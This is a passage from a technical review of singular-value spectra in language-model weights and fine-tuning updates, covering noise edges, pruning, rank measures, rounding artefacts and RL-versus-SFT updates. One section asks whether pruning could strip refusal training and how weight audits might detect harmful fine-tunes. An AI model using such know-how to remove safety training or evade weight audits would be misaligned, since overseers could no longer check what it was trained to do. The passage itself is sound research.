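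Dewage and colleagues also set the noise edge too low for square matrices. They estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix, this gives about a third of the true variance, though they describe it as slightly off. The standard edge formula then puts the cutoff at 57% of the true edge. A square matrix of pure noise would have 31% of its singular values above that cutoff, holding 72% of its energy. The value matrices of Llama 2 have 34% of their singular values above it, holding 79% of the energy, so most of those apparent outliers could be part of the random bulk.

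Randomly shuffling the matrix's entries, a simple control, would have revealed this problem. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses this control, which keeps the sizes of the entries but destroys any pattern among them. An outlier that remains after the shuffle comes from a few huge weights, not from a direction that many weights share. A cutoff that still flags about a third of the singular values after shuffling is too low.

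The Mistral result shows that the strongest third of the singular directions is indispensable, but it is little evidence about outliers in the strict sense. The results for the bulk are more informative. The cutoff is so low that the singular values deleted from Llama 2 lie well within the range expected from noise, yet deleting them removed 62% of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU and 10% on HellaSwag.

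The collapse of Llama 3 after losing about a fifth of the singular values in its value matrices is harder to interpret. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, so its value matrices are much smaller than its query matrices. Dewage and colleagues suggest that the learned structure is therefore spread across many of their directions. But the PIQA score barely changed. On MMLU the model must name the letter of the right option, whereas the other two benchmarks compare the probabilities it gives to whole answers. MMLU scores fell to chance in every subject group, which could mean that the deletion broke the link between answers and letters without erasing much knowledge. The experiment also used only one random selection of bulk values, and another might have done less harm.

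### Damage does not prove storage

If a model loses an ability in such a test, that doesn't prove the deleted part stored it. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues describe training an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, so that those layers contained nothing learned. It reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for a network with every layer trained. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80% of their sum (not their energy) was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50% accuracy, while the one with random layers fell to chance.

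The later layers had learned to use the outputs of those particular random matrices, so they depended on those exact matrices. The random bulk of a pretrained language model's weight matrices could matter in the same way, as an arbitrary but fixed transformation that the rest of the network has adapted to. This could also happen within an update, since full fine-tuning changes all the layers together and one layer may come to rely on an accidental change in another. Deleting part of the spectrum can therefore show that a behavior depends on that part, but showing that the part encodes the behavior requires more evidence, such as the behavior appearing when that part alone is added to the original model.

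### Outliers at the small end

Staats and colleagues ran their main experiments on BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1-8B. The query matrices had the clearest outliers above the range, while the attention-output matrices mostly stayed inside it. Many matrices in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, also had singular values below the range.

Such small outliers can occur only in matrices that aren't square. BERT's feed-forward matrices are 3072 by 768, so the smallest singular value in their noise range is a third of the largest. Before training, these matrices transmit a fair amount along every direction, so training can make a direction an outlier by weakening it.

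Staats and colleagues checked whether the outliers reflect the data by comparing the input side of each singular direction with the activation covariance matrix, which records how the inputs to a layer vary together over a body of text. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the axes of that variation. They scored each singular direction by its largest dot product with any eigenvector. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the outliers at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, while directions inside the noise range scored much lower. In Pythia, the directions with large singular values had begun to align with the data after the first 1,000 training steps, and those with small singular values did so only late in pretraining.

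A high overlap shows that a direction is related to the data, but little of the data may lie along it, because the inputs may hardly vary along the best-matching axis. The removal test addresses this limitation by measuring how much worse the model predicts text without a group of directions. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix by size into ten equal groups, then deleted one group at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth did the most harm, but in the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting a group from the middle. Sorting directions by strength can therefore put important ones last in a real model, as it did in the toy example.

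### Before and after fine-tuning

In their BERT experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the largest tenth did severe damage in both cases. Deleting the smallest tenth mattered only after fine-tuning; deleting it beforehand made no difference beyond the variation among five runs.

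Staats and colleagues first took the contrast to mean that fine-tuning works primarily through the small singular values. In the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, which is the one to rely on, they claim only that the smallest tenth of singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

Even so, the comparison is confounded, because fine-tuning can repair the damage only when the deletion comes first. The model might have depended on its small singular values all along, as Pythia did, with fine-tuning making up for their loss when they were deleted beforehand. Deleting the smallest tenth both before and after fine-tuning, with no training after either deletion, would separate the two explanations. The test would need a measure that makes sense at both points, such as how well the model predicts text.

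Other evidence gives the idea some support. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park) reports that fine-tuning can reuse the strong components of the pretrained weights, while the weak ones are more task-specific and need substantial adaptation. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small undated project on a compact relative of BERT, also found that the smallest singular values matter after fine-tuning, mainly in the early feed-forward layers, but that their importance faded as fine-tuning continued. If that pattern is general, the BoolQ result could depend on when training stopped.

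### Would pruning weak directions remove safety training?

Staats and colleagues warn that pruning could erase a model's alignment, but they base this on the BoolQ result and don't test it directly. BoolQ measures whether BERT answers reading questions correctly, and none of their experiments measures whether a model refuses a harmful request.

The inference requires two further things. Refusal would have to depend on the weak directions of W as strongly as accuracy on BoolQ did, although refusal is a much simpler output that many prompts share. It would also have to fail before the model's general abilities do. A pruned model that can no longer write a coherent sentence has in some sense lost its safety training, but nobody would deploy it. The dangerous case is a model that stays useful but stops refusing, and a single accuracy score can't reveal it. The warning is a reasonable argument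 for testing refusal after compression, which a later section covers, but it is very weak evidence about where safety training sits.

Other experiments show that models can lose weak directions without harm. Sharma, Ash and Misra's method, LASER, deletes the weaker singular directions of selected matrices after training. Deleting them often improved performance significantly without retraining. To reconcile this with their own result, Staats and colleagues argue that the weak directions had not yet become important, because Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for the task first. They also suggest that the deleted directions might have held changes from alignment training, which can reduce performance on some tasks. Measuring refusal before and after applying LASER would test this guess. Because LASER changes only selected matrices, its results don't show that weak directions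 are dispensable everywhere.

Pruning methods based on random matrix theory usually fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve to the spectrum and treat everything inside its range as noise, as *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) describes. In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with alternatives on a vision transformer, an image classifier built much like a language model. The unpruned network classified 85.1% of test images correctly. With half the prunable weights set to zero and a short retraining after each round of pruning, accuracy was 81.7% when they removed the smallest individual weights, 82.6% when they removed the part below the noise edge, and 83.3% with their own method, which uses the fit to decide how much to cut from each layer and then restores the weights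 that turn out to matter most. At 70% removal, the three accuracies were 67.4%, 71.5% and 77.9%.

The noise edge is therefore a useful guide to what can be removed from a network, though Berlyand and colleagues call deleting everything below it too coarse and do not claim that every direction there is noise. Layers also differ a great deal. The Marchenko-Pastur curve fitted 99.7% of the spectrum almost perfectly in one matrix of the network, but the fit was poor in another. Because the network was retrained after every cut, the scores measure what it can recover from, much as in the version of the BoolQ experiment where deletion came first. The retraining used the original image task, so it directly repaired the ability being tested. If a developer pruned a chat model and then retrained it on ordinary text, the retraining would not directly repair its refusals in this way.

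Berlyand and colleagues also prove a condition for safe pruning that doesn't involve singular values. An image keeps its correct label if the gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score is more than twice the largest change that pruning makes to any score. The noise edge helps bound that change if the deleted part is random and independent of the data. Otherwise, the change depends on how strongly the actual inputs activate the deleted directions. The same reasoning would apply to refusal, where pruning would be most likely to affect harmful prompts that the model only narrowly refuses. *Shortcuts in the Tail* applies the same kind of deletion to the update alone, which leaves the pretrained weights intact.

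## Measured spectra of fine-tuning updates compared with noise

Published descriptions of the spectra of fine-tuning updates seem to contradict one another, even though question (a), whether an update's own spectrum has outliers, should be easy to answer once decomposing ΔW instead of W removes the leftover starting values. *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals* (Ryu, Seo and Yoo, 2023) plots the singular values of updates beside a Marchenko-Pastur reference, for a relative of BERT fine-tuned on language-understanding tasks. It reports a much lower effective rank in the updates than in the pretrained weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that full fine-tuning updates have 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA updates. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language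 Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning have 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank.

Altaf shows that most of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. After SFT on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the update's singular values are at least a hundredth as large as the largest one, compared with 99.6% for noise, so by that count the update is almost indistinguishable from a random matrix. But the stable rank computed from the same singular values is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and the top direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise.

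### Five ways to count directions

Each measure Altaf compares counts directions, and the count can be divided by the maximum possible rank. Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the energy, and qᵢ is its singular value divided by the sum of all singular values.

- Threshold count: the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest. A direction at exactly 1% has a ten-thousandth of the top direction's energy but counts just as much.
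- Effective rank, or eRank: exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of the singular values. It equals k if k directions are equally strong and the rest are zero. It uses singular values and not their squares, so weak directions keep much of their influence.
- 90% energy rank: the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy.
- Participation ratio: 1/Σ pᵢ². Squaring the shares makes strong directions matter more.
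- Stable rank: 1/p₁, which depends only on the top direction's share.

The example from the first section, a direction of strength 0.05 added to 4096 by 4096 noise, shows how differently these respond to an outlier. The first two columns of numbers below follow from the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the other two are averages that Altaf measured over the 168 attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Altaf's noise is the difference between two random initializations of the model.

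| Measure, as a share of the maximum | Square noise | Square noise plus one direction | Noise, Qwen2.5-0.5B | SFT update, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 98.7% | 95% | 99.6% | 97.3% |
| Effective rank | 80.5% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 81.6% |
| 90% energy rank | 51% | 51% | 71.6% | 54.1% |
| Participation ratio | 50% | 35% | 75.4% | 38.1% |
| Stable rank | 25% | 1.6% | 43.6% | 9.7% |
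| Energy in the top direction | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

(The two noise columns differ because most of Qwen's matrices are not square, and the singular values of rectangular noise lie closer together.)

The added direction sharply lowers the stable rank but barely changes the effective rank or the 90% energy rank. A researcher using only the latter two would miss an outlier that is obvious in a plot. The threshold count also depends heavily on its cutoff. With a cutoff of 10% instead of 1%, the count is 79% for the SFT update and 96% for noise.

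The real update also has an effective rank 12% below that of noise and a 90% energy rank about a quarter below. Adding a single direction to noise could not lower both this much. Removing the top direction raises the update's stable rank only to 12.6%, against 44.0% for noise without its own top direction. The update therefore has some strong directions followed by a long, gradually sloping tail that holds most of the energy, rather than a few spikes on top of a flat random bulk. Structured inputs and the optimizer could both produce such a slope, as the theory section explained. A Marchenko-Pastur edge can still separate out the directions that are too strong for independent noise, but the remaining directions do not look like independent noise either.

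The concentration also varies by type of matrix. In the SFT update, the stable rank is 3.2% of the maximum for query matrices (25.2% for noise) and 25.1% for value matrices (53.5% for noise). On average, the update is more concentrated than the pretrained weights, whose stable rank is 17.8% of the maximum, but the two are about equally concentrated in the feed-forward down-projection matrices.

These figures also explain the results of Biderman and colleagues, who continued the pretraining of Llama 2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and decomposed a 4096 by 4096 query matrix. In both the pretrained matrix and the update, it took about half of the directions to hold 90% of the energy. In pure noise of that shape it takes 51%, so this measure could not have distinguished the three. They also found that adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix gives a spectrum like that of the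 fine-tuned one, and concluded that there was nothing extraordinary about the fine-tuned spectrum. But they compared spectra of the whole matrix W, where even a clear outlier of the update disappears, as the previous section showed.

Biderman and colleagues are careful about what their result implies. They note that low-rank solutions may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find them, and that instruction tuning might produce less spread-out updates than the continued pretraining they decomposed. Their own LoRA runs support the first point. On programming instructions, a rank-256 LoRA reached 0.498 on the coding benchmark HumanEval and full fine-tuning reached 0.497. (LoRA has side effects of its own on the spectrum of W, including new dominant directions, which the next section covers.)

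### The same outliers without alignment training

Outliers would be a sign of alignment only if other kinds of training did not produce them. Altaf tested this by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on four kinds of text: Wikipedia articles, Wikipedia articles with each document's words in random order, Python code, and 10,000 instruction examples from Alpaca. All runs used the same optimizer settings and made three passes over the data. Each pass covered between 1.7 and 1.9 million tokens, and the number was about the same for every run on a given model.

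Preference training also had a control. Starting from the Qwen SFT model, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The swap keeps the prompts, the answers and the amount of training the same but leaves no consistent preference to learn.

| Matrix | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Top direction's energy | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M | Top direction's energy |
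|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 9.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia update | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Code update | 9.4% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Scrambled-text update | 4.2% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| DPO update | 5.3% | 5.8% | not run | not run |
| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 5.5% | 5.7% | not run | not run |
| Pretrained weights | 17.8% | 2.2% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Noise | 43.6% | 0.6% | 35.4% | 0.5% |

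On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code are within half a percentage point of one another. On SmolLM2, the stable rank does depend on the data, with instruction tuning between the other two. Repeating each run with a new seed and data sample changed the stable rank by at most 0.03 points, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the difference. The code runs took fewer optimizer steps because Python files are long. When Altaf matched steps instead of tokens, the code update became less concentrated, but instruction tuning was still not an outlier among the runs.

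On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model trained on real labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time (74% in a second run), while the control did so 51% of the time, which is chance. Surprisingly, the two updates still have nearly the same shape and the same total size to three digits. AdamW's rescaling of each gradient probably helps equalize the sizes, and uneven inputs can create outliers without any learning, as explained in the theory section.

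An important weakness of this result is that the real DPO run learned only a modest preference. Its mean training loss was 0.69, about the same as DPO's starting loss of ln 2 (0.693), when the model still matches its reference. Much stronger preference training might change the spectrum in ways that this run did not.

Scrambled text gives the most concentrated update on both models, with a stable rank 39 times lower than that of noise on SmolLM2. Altaf does not know why. One possible reason, based on the accumulation argument in the theory section, is that if word order carries no information, most examples train the model to do the same few things, such as predicting common words regardless of context. The model also never fits this text well (its loss is 5.4, against 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia), so the errors that drive this training may not fade.

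Altaf tested part of this idea by checking whether the top directions of the Qwen updates push the output toward frequent tokens. In the last third of the layers, the correlation with token frequency averaged 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for SFT and 0.19 for code, so the effect seems common to fine-tuning rather than specific to scrambled text. Whatever the cause, a detector that looked for unusually concentrated updates would rank the scrambled-text updates as the most suspicious, although they teach the model nothing about how to behave.

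Spectra may still help to compare models trained with the same method, even if no spectral shape indicates alignment in general. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained small LoRA updates with DPO to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. A classifier using the size, shape and directions of the updates separated the two groups perfectly, but the test sets had only two to five updates per group. The classifier also failed completely on updates built by another method.

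Altaf, an independent researcher, tested only models of at most half a billion parameters, using a single 6 GB graphics card. Outliers appeared in the controls without alignment training, so their presence doesn't prove that such training took place. None of the runs taught a specific behavior such as refusal, so the results don't establish what a narrow behavioral edit would add to the spectrum.

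### What the directions add

The matrix −ΔW has the same singular values as ΔW, but adding it moves the model in the opposite direction. We therefore can't tell from the spectrum alone whether a model learned a preference or its reverse. Altaf also compared the directions of the updates.

One comparison measures the overlap between the spaces spanned by two updates' top 16 output directions. Identical spaces score 1, and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on the same kind of data with different seeds and samples scored 0.26 to 0.32 on Qwen and 0.34 to 0.51 on SmolLM2. Runs on different kinds of data scored lower, 0.20 to 0.22 on Qwen and 0.12 to 0.13 on SmolLM2, but still several times the random value. Some of the top output directions therefore recur even when the kind of text changes. Uneven inputs cannot fully explain the outliers, because purely random errors would give random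 output directions.

The overlap did not separate real preferences from swapped ones. The real DPO update scored 0.28 against a second real run and 0.27 against the control. This measure ignores signs, so it would give a perfect score to an update and its negative.

The signed cosine of two updates is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, signs included, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. It is 1 for identical updates, −1 for opposite ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Two independent random 896 by 896 matrices would typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero.

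| Updates compared (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | Signed cosine | Training examples in common |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and SFT, new seed and sample | 0.189 | 19% |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia, new seed and sample | 0.080 | 1% |
| SFT and Wikipedia | 0.006 | none |
| DPO and DPO, new seed and sample | 0.084 | 16% |
| DPO and its half-swapped control | 0.040 | 100% |
| Second DPO run and the half-swapped control | 0.001 | 16% |

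If two updates of equal size consist of a common part plus independent remainders, their cosine equals the common part's share of the energy. Under this assumption, only about 8% of the energy in a Wikipedia update on Qwen would recur in a new run on different articles, compared with 33% on SmolLM2. Much of an update's energy is therefore specific to one run, which is consistent with a large tail that is partly due to chance.

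In the DPO rows, two runs with real labels agree far more with each other than either does with the control, so the directions contain information about the preference that the spectrum lacks. The cleanest comparison is between 0.084 for two real-label runs and 0.001 for a real-label run and the control, because both pairs share 16% of their examples. But the control reverses the labels on about half of those shared examples, so their effects largely cancel in that comparison and add up when both runs use real labels. Some of the 0.084 could therefore reflect the shared examples and not a general preference. Altaf had only one control run on one model and does not treat 0.084 as a measure of the preference alone.

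The signed cosine also requires a second update whose training is known. An auditor without one can compute the spectrum of the update being audited, but not its signed cosine.

### Thirteen released updates

Post-training for released instruct models is much longer and more varied than these small runs. Altaf compared the update between each of thirteen pairs of official checkpoints with Gaussian noise of the same shapes. Seven pairs consist of a pretrained model and its instruct version. Three are successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, whose training data is public, and three involve models specialized in code or mathematics. The last two columns concern rounding, which the next part explains.

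| Update | Size relative to W | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above the rounding floor | Entries exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, instruct | 8.1% | 8.6% | 35.4% | 96% | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2-360M, instruct | 7.6% | 3.9% | 35.6% | 95% | 2.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, instruct | 6.2% | 7.5% | 33.6% | 91% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 7.8% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 97% | 2.2% |
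| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 1.2% | 5.1% | 43.2% | 78% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | 12.4% | 34.2% | 99% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 97% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 8.0% | 33.6% | not computed | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 13% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 100% | 0.2% |
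| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 19.1% | 43.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 100% | 0.1% |

Every update is 1.6 to 27 times as concentrated as noise, and each has the tens to hundreds of outliers per matrix mentioned in the first section. This answers question (a) for ordinary post-training, at least for models with up to eight billion parameters.

The instruct models share no spectral pattern. The coding specialist is more concentrated than the instruct model of the same family at half a billion parameters, but less concentrated at 1.5 billion. The training recipes differ in so many ways that neither comparison is much evidence about the effect of content. Results can differ widely even with the same starting model. The official instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 28.0%, while Altaf's SFT of that model gave 9.7%, and the reason is unknown.

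The OLMo SFT model was trained from a late pretraining checkpoint that the developers published on a separate branch, but the main release of the base model was mistaken for its parent. The cosine between the main release's weights and the SFT model's is 0.00, whereas a real parent and child score above 0.99. Yet the difference between these two unrelated models has a stable rank of 7.7%, almost the same as the 8.0% of the real SFT update. Trained weights are far from random, so subtracting one set from another leaves plenty of outliers. A concentrated difference therefore doesn't establish that one model came from the other, and it is worth checking that two checkpoints are related before comparing anything else.

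### When rounding looks like an update

Developers usually release weights in bf16, a format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, a common size for a weight, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that gap, or 0.00006, rounds back to the old value. The typical change per weight in Altaf's DPO runs is only slightly larger, about 0.00007, so rounding can erase a large part of such an update. In some of the project's first runs, the weights stayed in bf16 during training, and between 77% and 98% of them never changed. For the reported runs, Altaf kept the weights in a 32-bit format and checked that nearly all of them had changed.

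Rounding also adds small errors to the changes that survive. To estimate the effect in released models, Altaf simulated the rounding errors of both checkpoints and used the largest singular value of the resulting matrix as a floor, because rounding alone can't produce a stronger direction. For most of the pairs, over 90% of the update's directions are above the floor. The share is 13% for the OLMo 2 DPO stage, where 39% of the entries of ΔW are exactly zero, and 3% for the RL stage, where 52% are zero.

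These shares are probably too low. The simulation draws independent errors for the two checkpoints, but a weight that barely moves gets the same rounding error in both, and the errors cancel. Even so, most of what a threshold count would find in these two updates could be rounding error. Their very low stable ranks come from a few real directions on top of that error, and Altaf draws no conclusion from them about preference training. Nearly all of OLMo's post-training change happened in the SFT stage, the only one of the three stages whose update is large enough to measure well.

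The same problem affects Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that updates have nearly full rank. They reported that, in released bf16 checkpoints, reinforcement learning and preference tuning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. They considered it notable that such sparse updates have nearly full rank, and inferred that training selects a small set of weights that can still act in nearly every direction.

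However, scattered changes almost always have a high rank. Suppose training changes a 4096 by 4096 matrix along only one direction, so the change has rank one, and rounding then erases 95% of its entries at random. Each row keeps about 205 nonzero entries in its own random pattern, and the resulting matrix has close to full rank. We can therefore infer very little from a rank of 99% about how many directions the training used. Mukherjee and colleagues also don't report a noise comparison or the tolerance they used to calculate rank.

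Zhu and colleagues question the sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001, but a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gaps between bf16 numbers grow with their size. Zhu and colleagues checked for exact equality and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RLVR and at most 19% after SFT. When they raised the learning rate enough for the small changes to survive rounding, most of the sparsity disappeared.

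Still, they argue that limited precision is only part of the explanation, because the training software accumulates gradients in a 32-bit format and the visible changes occur in similar places across runs. A later section covers what RL updates look like after their weaker directions are deleted.

### Does an unchanged effective rank make post-training superficial?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style or format to use. To look for evidence of this in the weights, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, computed the effective rank of W, not of ΔW, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training. They found almost no difference. For example, one attention key matrix in Qwen3-14B has an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They conclude that post-training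 largely preserves the singular directions of the weights, and that this supports the hypothesis.

That conclusion about directions doesn't follow, because effective rank depends only on the singular values. Replacing every singular direction of W with a random one would leave the effective rank unchanged. A small update also can't change the singular values much, by the bound given in the theory section. The measure is also rather insensitive to learning in general. In Altaf's results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, effective rank is 92.8% of the maximum for random matrices and 84.6% for the pretrained weights. Since all of pretraining corresponds to a gap of only about eight points, a gap near zero after post-training is weak evidence that post-training is superficial.

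Altaf tested the argument by adding a random update to each of Qwen3-0.6B's pretrained weight matrices, the same size as the real update to that matrix. Altaf then measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in the effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 59.5% | none |
| Pretrained + Gaussian update, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
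| Pretrained + update with the real singular values but random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct (pretrained + real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

A random update ruins the model but changes the effective rank by no more than half a percent. So a nearly unchanged effective rank can't distinguish a working assistant from a broken model, or a shallow change from a deep one. The real update changed the effective rank less than the random one did, here and in the six other pairs of pretrained and instruct models, so there is some structure in how post-training changes W, but it is visible only by comparison with a random update.

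The third row is the most relevant to where behavior sits. Its update has exactly the same singular values as the real one, including the outliers and the tail, and differs only in its directions. It is nearly as destructive as Gaussian noise, which supports the first section's point that the spectrum alone is not enough to determine what an update does.

The gap between 5% and 64.5% accuracy exaggerates the damage from the random updates, because the prompt formats differed. The pretrained models got a plain-text prompt with eight worked examples, and the instruct model got its own chat format. When Altaf gave the plain-text prompt to the pretrained weights plus the real update, accuracy was only 19.9%, largely because the model wrote long chat-style answers and ran out of space. Among answers that finished, 42% were correct, compared with 7% to 8% with the random updates, so the random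 updates still did damage. The test covered one model and one task.

These results don't show that post-training is deep. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a model to a given level of performance. Post-trained models hardly improved in mathematics or instruction following beyond about 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, while pretrained models needed far more to perform well. Post-training therefore seems to make existing abilities easier to reach, though the paper notes that the post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect. This claim is about what a model can do with a little added information, so it doesn't depend on the rank of any matrix.

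### Shrinking the tail of an update

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, computes the effective rank of ΔW, keeps that many of the strongest directions, and multiplies the rest by a factor λ below 1. This is meant to move an instruct model partway back toward its pretrained version and recover some variety in its answers. The edit raised the average score over five benchmarks by 0.38 to 1.71 points in all seven models tested. If this result holds, the weakest directions of an update do some harm.

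The cutoff is very high because the effective rank of a real update is close to that of noise. On Qwen3-0.6B, Timber leaves 83% of the directions unchanged, which hold 98.9% of the energy, and shrinks the rest, the tail. The model's largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. This gain accounts for four fifths of the model's average improvement. But deleting the tail gave 23.4%. It would be odd for shrinking the tail to add five points when deleting it doesn't help, and with so few questions, chance is a simpler explanation.

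Altaf's replication supports the same conclusion. At each of the three values of λ that Wu and colleagues searched, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond changed by less than a point, give or take about three points. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Altaf limited the model to shorter answers and did not test its thinking mode, where they also report gains. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, accuracy stayed at 62.3% with Timber's recommended setting.

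Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 instead, with no spectral cutoff, raised GSM8K accuracy to 65.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, the same scaling lowered accuracy from 25.9% to 22.9%, a drop just within the margin of error. In these tests, then, the overall strength of an update matters more than which weak directions are shrunk.

Altaf also deleted parts of the update and tested the result on the first 300 GSM8K problems. Removing Timber's tail, which held about 1% of the energy, made no measurable difference. Using the stable rank as the cutoff removed a tail with 59% of the energy, and accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.3%.

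The pretrained model already solves 59.5% of the GSM8K problems with a suitable prompt, so the update added little that a deletion could remove. The small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the strongest directions carry most of what the model learned in post-training. Zhang and colleagues use a better test, deleting parts of LoRA updates and measuring how far the model departs from its pretrained behavior. The best measure of a behavioral edit is a behavior the pretrained model almost never shows, such as refusing a harmful request.

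## Where updates fall relative to the pretrained weights' main directions

Altaf's random updates had realistic singular values and still ruined the model, so an update's directions matter. Whether an update falls along the principal directions of the pretrained matrix W (question (b)) depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning (RL) leaves those directions almost unchanged, SFT often changes them more, and LoRA can add strong directions that W did not have. Much of the difference between RL and SFT arises because RL updates are usually far smaller.

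### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain the location of RLVR updates by three "gates".

The first is a limit on how far each step can change the model's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers. In RLVR the model learns from answers it has just written, so a step mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. Zhu and colleagues measure this shift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the KL divergence for a step is at most K, the weights change by at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the policy's sensitivity to the weights along the least sensitive direction available to the step. The bound applies to each step separately, so the total change over thousands of steps can exceed it.

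The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained weights. Under a fixed KL limit, weights can move further in directions that affect the policy less, and Zhu and colleagues argue that these directions lie away from the principal ones. They support this with a standard theorem that bounds how far the top k directions of a pretrained matrix W can turn. The sine of the angle is at most the update's largest singular value divided by the gap between W's kth and next singular values. If the update's largest singular value is 0.05 and the gap is 0.5, the top directions turn by at most about 6 degrees. This explains why small updates preserve W's main directions. But the theorem applies to small updates from any training method, so it doesn't explain why RL updates would point away from those directions.

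The third gate is numerical precision: rounding hides the smallest changes in the stored weights, which makes the pattern look sparser than it is.

The previous section's contrast in unchanged weights (36–92% after RL, 0.6–18.8% after SFT) also appears within a single pipeline. SFT of Qwen3-8B-Base into the reasoning model Klear-Reasoner left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and the RL stage that followed left 69.5% unchanged. Different RL runs from the same starting model also tend to change the same weights. For five runs from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sets of changed weights in a middle layer shared 55–60% of their union on average, compared with 37–47% expected by chance.

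### Spectral drift mostly follows size

Zhu and colleagues used two measures to compare W before and after training. Spectral drift is the overall change in W's singular values, relative to their original size. Subspace rotation is the set of angles between the old and new top k directions. In Klear-Reasoner and two other models, RL caused little drift or rotation, while SFT caused substantially more of both.

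*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured the size and spectral effect of updates in 12 training chains, including Klear-Reasoner's. Each chain consists of a starting model and the versions trained from it. The table below shows some of the results. Its last column gives the largest change in any singular value of W, as a share of W's largest singular value, averaged over matrices.

| Starting model | Training | Size relative to W | Largest singular value change |
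|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT (Klear-Reasoner) | 29% | 8.63% |
| Klear-Reasoner after SFT | RL | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT | 1.9% | 0.08% |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | DPO (Zephyr) | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PPO | 0.1% | 0.01% |

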